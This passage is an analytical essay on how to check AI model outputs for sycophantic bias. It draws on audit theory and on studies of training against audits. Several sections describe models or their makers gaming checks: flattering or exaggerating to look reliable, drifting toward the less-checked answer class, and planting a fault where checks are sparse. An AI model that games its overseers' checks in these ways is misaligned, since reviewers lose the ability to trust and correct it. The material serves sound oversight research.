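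Even exact information about a model's bias may not be enough for overseers to check the right outputs. In Montanari and Nunnari's experiment with coloured balls, described earlier, participants learned from the instructions how each expert was biased, but many still failed to use this information properly.

A warning that only makes checkers more suspicious could do harm. Suppose it raises the share of errors they catch from 37.5% to 50%, but also raises the share of right outputs they reject from 18% to 30%. In 100 agreements, 34 of them wrong, checkers would go from fixing 13 errors and introducing 12 to fixing 17 and introducing 20. A reviewer who counted only the errors caught would think the warning had worked. A proper test could involve warning half of the checkers, giving all of them the same mix of right and wrong outputs with known answers, and counting both the errors they miss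 and the right outputs they reject.

Until someone has done that, it seems safer to use the direction of the bias to choose which outputs to check, but not to tell the checkers what it is. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone with no prior view who doesn't know which side the model favours. For a factual claim, the checker could receive the user's question without the user's opinion or the model's verdict, answer it independently, and then compare their answer with the model's. This takes longer than looking for mistakes in the model's answer, so a reviewer could do fewer checks. It also won't work for a report of finished work, because the checker has to inspect what the agent did, but they could still do that before reading the agent's summary.

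## What happens when the model or its maker adapts to the rule?

The calculations so far use fixed error rates for the model, but a checking rule can change those rates. Even if the model has no aims of its own, training can reward outputs that pass the checks, which makes those outputs more common, and a company can tune its model to look reliable to the people checking it. A model with aims of its own could also choose what to report with the rule in mind.

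### Training on the results of checks

Suppose a developer checks 200 of 1,000 outputs and uses the results as a training signal. An output loses one point only if a check finds it wrong. Half of the users' claims are true, and the developer checks 200 (28%) of the 725 outputs that agree with the user's claim and none of those that disagree.

Take a claim that is 90% likely to be true, given everything the model has learned. Agreeing with it costs 0.28 × 0.1, or about 0.03 points on average, while disagreeing costs nothing. Training would therefore push the model towards disagreeing, even with claims that are almost certainly true. In general, agreeing costs less than disagreeing only if the probability that the claim is true is above

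check rate for agreements / (check rate for agreements + check rate for disagreements).

With equal check rates, this threshold is 50%, so the model does best by agreeing with claims that are probably true. With no checks on disagreements, the threshold is 100%. A random floor of 10%, which puts 173 checks on agreements and 27 on disagreements, lowers it to 71%.

The developer can remove the remaining distortion by dividing each penalty by the check rate of its class, the same weighting that Zrnic and Candès use for their estimates. The penalty is then about four points for an error found among the agreements and about ten for one found among the disagreements, and the threshold returns to 50%.

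Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, also treat training as adaptation to checks. They say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In their theory, a solver produces answers, an auditor decides whether to check each one, and both learn from rewards. The two are in balance when

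audit rate = solver's gain from a bad answer / (reward for passing − penalty for being caught)

share of good answers = (auditor's reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If a bad answer gains the solver 2 points and being caught leaves it 10 points worse off than passing, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If the auditor gains 9 points for a catch, loses 1 point for each audit, and loses another for each false alarm, 80% of the answers are good. A heavier penalty that doubles the solver's gap to 20 points halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 80%, because the auditor checks less as the solver becomes more careful.

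This balance isn't stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They tested this on a small coding model that could write a solution or decline, with a second model as auditor. Wrong solutions fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On 400 problems from another benchmark, 57% of the responses from the coding model trained with adjusted rewards were wrong solutions, compared with 84% for one trained on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it also declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall.

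The auditor examined every response except declining. In a variant without an auditor, where declining earned a reward, the solver declined almost everything. These results come from one training run per method, but they show how easily training can move a model towards the response that the rules treat most leniently.

### A company that wants its model to look reliable

Cheng and Reshidi study a company that gains nothing in itself from its assistant agreeing with users. Suppose a user tells the assistant they expect a roof repair to cost $1,000, and the assistant finds evidence that, taken alone, points to $2,000. The evidence is noisy, so the best estimate lies between the two, and closer to $2,000 if the evidence is reliable.

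In the paper's numerical example, the user's view is $1,000 and the evidence suggests $2,000. A model as reliable as the company advertises should move 97% of the way toward the evidence and answer $1,970. The user's actual model is weaker on this topic and should move only 30% of the way, to $1,300. Because the user doesn't know which kind of model is answering, an answer far from the user's own view is a sign of reliability.

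The company decides in advance how the model turns its estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy. The user then checks some of the answers, and each check reveals the truth. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the answers come from a model as reliable as advertised, which means minimizing

mismatch + *D*₀ × average check rate + average of [check rate × (answer − estimate)²] / 2*v*.

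The mismatch is how much the model's overall pattern of answers differs from that of a model as reliable as advertised, measured by relative entropy. This mismatch hurts the company even if nobody checks, because timid answers suggest a weak model. *D*₀ is the average damage from checking an honest answer, which arises because the weaker model's estimates tend to be farther from the truth. The last term is the extra damage when a check exposes a distorted answer, where *v* is the uncertainty (variance) that would remain after an answer from a model as reliable as advertised.

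No pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best policy. If the company distorts honest answers slightly, the benefit is proportional to the distortion and the damage from exposure is proportional to its square, so the benefit is larger when the distortion is small enough. Honesty could be best only if the advantage of bold answers and the advantage of rarely checked ones cancelled exactly at every distance from the user's view. They can't, because the advantage of boldness grows without limit as answers get farther from that view, while the advantage of avoiding a check is at most *D*₀.

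If users check every answer at the same rate, the model's best policy is to exaggerate. If they check a quarter of answers, the model should multiply its distance from the user's view by about 1.19, so it would say $1,357 instead of $1,300. Under the formula, the factor falls from 1.80 with no checks to 1.06 when users check everything, so more checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

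The result changes if users check surprising answers more. In the example, the check rate starts at zero for answers that match the user's view and rises towards a quarter for distant ones. The company then does best to imitate a different pattern of answers, in which each answer's weight is multiplied by

exp(−*D*₀ × check rate).

*D*₀ is about 9.6 here, so an answer that users check a quarter of the time gets about one eleventh of the weight it would have if they never checked it. This pulls the best policy towards the user's view. The model flatters in the 85% or so of its assessments that are closest to what the user already believes, and exaggerates in the rest.

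The theory also predicts that flattery varies by topic. It disappears where the model is nearly as reliable as advertised, because a check then reveals little. It also disappears where the model knows almost nothing, because its honest estimates would all be close to the user's view and make its weakness obvious. Advertising higher reliability leads the model to flatter on more topics, because each check then does more damage. A company that advertises its assistant's skill at mathematics could therefore make it more sycophantic on tax questions.

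### What the opposite rule would do

Cheng and Reshidi don't study users who check answers more heavily when they agree with them, but the weighting in their theory suggests how the company would respond. Answers close to the user's view would lose weight, so the company would gain by moving its answers away from that view. This would add to the exaggeration that already occurs when users check all answers at a similar rate, so the $1,300 estimate would probably end up even higher.

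A reviewer who noticed the exaggeration might treat it as the model's new bias and start checking surprising answers more, which could bring the flattery back. Reversing the rule each time the bias reversed wouldn't make the answers honest. Checking more answers, all at the same rate, would at least reduce the distortion.

### When it makes sense to check surprises

Cheng and Reshidi show that when answers are honest, the value to a user of checking one is proportional to the stakes times the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. More surprising answers are more likely to come from a reliable model, so they leave less uncertainty. Checking them more heavily is therefore rational only if the stakes rise with surprise by a greater percentage than the uncertainty falls.

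Suppose the user in their numerical example starts out thinking that the reliable and the weak model are equally likely. An answer that exactly matches the user's view then leaves about 11 times as much uncertainty as an answer two standard deviations away. The distant answer would be the better one to check only if its stakes were more than 11 times as high. That could happen if, for example, an employer blames the user only for errors that lead the user to depart from the usual practice.

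If the stakes are the same for every answer, the user should check the unsurprising answers more. This argument for checking agreement assumes that the answers are honest, so it doesn't depend on the model being sycophantic.

The theory describes numerical estimates, and its prediction of exaggeration can reverse for yes-or-no questions. In a 2006 model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which Cheng and Reshidi discuss, a source that wants to look reliable names the more likely of two answers too often, because a perfectly informed source would name it more often than a noisy one. So the prediction doesn't automatically extend to an AI model that tells users "you are right" or "you are wrong".

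Cheng and Reshidi also assume that the company can commit to a policy, that the user knows the policy, and that checks are perfect, although they argue that noisy checks wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid scrutiny. In their model, the company cares only about its reputation, whereas a real company would also lose customers if it annoyed them. The paper contains no data on how companies tune their models or how users check them.

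### Where checking one side works

In a well-known case from economics, directional checking works even though the reporter is entirely selfish. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a borrower who alone sees how much the funded project earns. The lender can find out only by paying for an audit.

Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract with fixed audit rules requires the borrower to repay a fixed amount, say $100, and the lender doesn't audit if the borrower pays it. If the borrower reports that the project earned too little, the lender always audits and the borrower pays less. The lender can safely skip audits of reported success because a false report of success would cost the borrower $100, while a false report of failure could save them money.

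Tax authorities can reason the same way. At a tax rate of 30%, hiding $10,000 of income saves a taxpayer $3,000, and inventing $10,000 costs them $3,000. A low reported income therefore deserves more suspicion than a high one, unless the taxpayer has another reason to look rich, such as a mortgage application.

If the contract works, every audited borrower turns out to be honest. A lender who judged audits by the errors they caught, as the earlier calculations do, would conclude that they were useless and stop auditing. Borrowers could then falsely report failure without being caught. When the reporter responds to the rule, the value of a check includes the false reports it prevents, so a clean record doesn't show that checking was unnecessary.

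Townsend also shows that auditing reports of failure at random can be better than auditing all of them. Suppose a borrower whose project earned $150 can either repay $100 and keep $50, or falsely report failure, repay $50, and keep $100 if the lie goes undetected. If a liar who is audited loses everything, and the borrower cares only about the average result, then auditing half of all reports of failure is enough to remove any gain from lying. Fewer audits would deter a borrower who dislikes risk.

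Economists later applied this reasoning to taxes and insurance. They found that it is generally best to audit some reports at random, and to reward people whose reports prove truthful when audited.

An AI model's disagreement is like a report of success only if disagreeing is penalized at the time and brings no later benefit. A model that learned from raters who liked agreement may once have been penalized for disagreeing. That penalty disappears if a developer trains the model on checks that cover only its agreements.

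### Building credibility first

A reporter may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are unknown. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel works out when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), summarizing this and later work, say that people typically build trust before they exploit it.

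Suppose an adviser loses $1 each time they give honest advice against their own interest, and could gain $20 from one unchecked false statement. If the client stops checking after ten accurate statements, the adviser can spend $10 on building trust and then gain $20. The ten honest statements looked like evidence of good character, but they would have been just as useful to a dishonest adviser.

A reviewer creates this opportunity by checking fewer disagreements each time the checks on a batch find no problems, until eventually there are no checks. If the client in the example always checked one statement in ten at random, and a discovered lie cost the adviser $200, the adviser would lose an average of $2 per false statement, gaining $20 nine times in ten and losing $200 the tenth time.

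Reviewers therefore have to commit to a minimum rate of random checks. The auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' theory makes no such commitment and checks less as the answers improve. A reviewer judged by how many errors they find will be tempted to do the same.

### Honest advisers who avoid sounding biased

Checks aimed at a known bias can also distort what honest advisers say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or always favour one option. For example, a financial adviser might want the client to invest well, or might be trying to get rid of surplus shares. The client hears the advice, acts on it, sees how the shares perform, and decides how much to trust the adviser next time.

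Suppose half of all advisers are honest and half are biased, and both kinds have information that is right 75% of the time. Biased advisers always say "buy" when their information favours buying, and also half the time when it doesn't. If an adviser says "don't buy", the probability that they are honest rises from 50% to 67% under Bayes' rule, whatever happens to the shares. If they say "buy" and the price falls, that probability drops to 29%. If they say "buy" and the price rises, it still drops, to 46%, because biased advisers say "buy" more often than honest ones even when the price is going to rise.

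Honest advisers therefore damage their reputation by saying "buy", even when they are right. They want the client to listen to them in future, so they may say "don't buy" when their information favours buying. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the current advice carries no information.

Judging advisers by their advice has benefits too. Biased advisers may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, and clients learn something about whom to trust. Any of these effects can be the largest, so Morris doesn't conclude that clients should ignore signs of bias.

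The problem depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. Morris notes that if biased advisers were equally likely to lean either way, honest ones could safely tell the truth, at least when there are only two things to say. Directional checking requires knowing the direction of the bias, but that knowledge also makes honest advice look suspicious when it agrees with the bias. Honest experts don't always adapt by avoiding the suspect position. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take that position to improve their reputation.

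A developer could cause the same distortion by penalizing signs of flattery instead of errors. Suppose this lowers a model's agreement with false claims from 50% to 30%, but also lowers its agreement with true claims from 95% to 80%. With 500 true and 500 false claims, total errors fall from 275 to 250, but wrong disagreements rise from 25 to 100, or from 9% to 22% of all disagreements. A disagreement also becomes weaker evidence that a claim is false, as its likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 3.5. A reviewer who checked only agreements would miss all 100 wrong disagreements.

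To avoid this, the developer should reward correct agreement as much as correct disagreement and penalize only confirmed errors. Even then, mistaken checks could discourage agreement. The checkers in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment rejected about 18% of correct answers. If similar checkers examined 28% of agreements and no disagreements, they would wrongly penalize about 5% of correct agreements and no correct disagreements.

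Evidence also helps, because Morris's result applies to judgments that the adviser can't prove. If the adviser could show afterwards what they had seen, concern for their reputation could keep them honest. When a model has to cite a source for its agreement, the reviewer can examine that source as well as which side the model took.

### A fault where nobody looks

Suppose someone who knows the check rates can put one serious fault anywhere in the 1,000 outputs. They might be a person who has tampered with the model, or the model itself might have reasons to do it. When half the claims are true, dividing the 200 checks in different ways gives these results:

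| Checks on agreements / disagreements | Ordinary errors caught | Chance of finding a fault among agreements | Chance of finding a fault among disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 69 | 28% | 0% |
| 173 / 27 (10% floor) | 62 | 24% | 10% |
| 145 / 55 (uniform) | 55 | 20% | 20% |

An adversary who is free to choose will put a fault in the class that is checked less, so moving checks from that class to the other makes the adversary's task easier. If a fault would do equal harm in either class, the best the reviewer can guarantee is a 20% chance of finding it, by checking both classes at the same rate. Past error rates don't matter here because the adversary doesn't have to follow them.

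If faults in agreements and disagreements do different amounts of harm, the two classes should be checked at different rates. Suppose a fault in a disagreement would do twice as much harm as one in an agreement. The reviewer can make the average undetected harm equal in both classes by checking about 7% of agreements and 54% of disagreements. These rates differ because the harms differ, not because of which way the model usually leans.

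Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply similar reasoning to people who make false claims for benefits. They assume that the authority announces its audit rates in advance, and that the applicants respond in the way that is worst for it. A false claim is worth the benefit minus the audit rate times the penalty. If one false claim were worth more than all the others, every applicant who lied would choose it, and some of the audits of other claims would be wasted. The authority therefore makes every false claim worth about the same amount, *u*, by setting

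audit rate = (benefit − *u*) / penalty.

Suppose the penalty is twice the benefit and the authority wants lying to be worth no more than $200. It should audit 30% of claims for $500 and 40% of claims for $1,000. Claims for $200 or less need no audits, since lying about them can't be worth more than $200. Two claims with the same benefit and penalty should be audited at the same rate.

In this theory, doubling the penalty lets the authority halve its audit rates without encouraging more lies. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, a heavier penalty also leads to fewer audits, but the auditor does not commit to a rate in advance and chooses it in response to the solver's behaviour. An authority that has committed to its rates can use a heavier penalty either to run fewer audits or to prevent more lies.

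### What the floor costs

In the 1,000-output example, each percentage point added to the floor moves about 2.75 checks from agreements to disagreements and catches about 0.7 fewer ordinary errors. This tradeoff is the same for every point, so the example gives no reason to stop at 10%.

If the only benefit were the chance of finding a planted fault, checking more of the disagreements would often not be worthwhile. If one batch in ten contains such a fault, always among the disagreements, then checking an extra percentage point of them finds it in one batch in 1,000. To justify that extra checking, the fault would have to do as much harm as about 700 ordinary errors. Such harm is unlikely from a model that marks practice questions, but quite possible from one that writes software for a hospital.

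The floor is more useful if the faults are repeated. With one fault in each of ten batches, a 10% floor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 89% for uniform checking. Checking only agreements would never find any. After finding one fault, the reviewer can go back and examine the rest of the disagreements.

A floor on checking can also act as a deterrent. A 10% chance of being caught is enough to stop someone who would lose more than nine times as much if caught as they would gain by succeeding. With uniform checking, the loss only has to be more than four times the gain. A company that could lose its customers may have that much to lose. What a model would lose is much less clear, so deterrence is a weaker argument for a floor when the concern is the model.

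The statistical case for the floor, made earlier, holds even if nobody would ever plant a fault.

### Which parts of the rule to keep secret

Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop the model or its maker from adapting to it. Training on the results of checks favours the less-checked class even if nobody tells the model the rule, and a company can learn the check rates from its customers' complaints.

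It is safer to choose audit rates that would still work if everyone knew them, and to keep secret only which outputs will be checked. In Townsend's random audits, the borrower knows the probability of an audit, and a random draw decides whether one takes place. Das and colleagues likewise assume that everyone knows the audit rates, which is how the rates can discourage false claims.

The reviewer can still investigate outputs that look suspicious. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends starting audits when monitoring crosses a threshold, but also sampling at random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Of the 200 checks, the reviewer could reserve some for random sampling before seeing the outputs, have a computer draw that sample after the model has finished, and use the rest where errors seem most likely.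 Extra checks for an urgent problem should come from the second group, because taking them from the random checks would leave a class unchecked while the reviewer is busy elsewhere.
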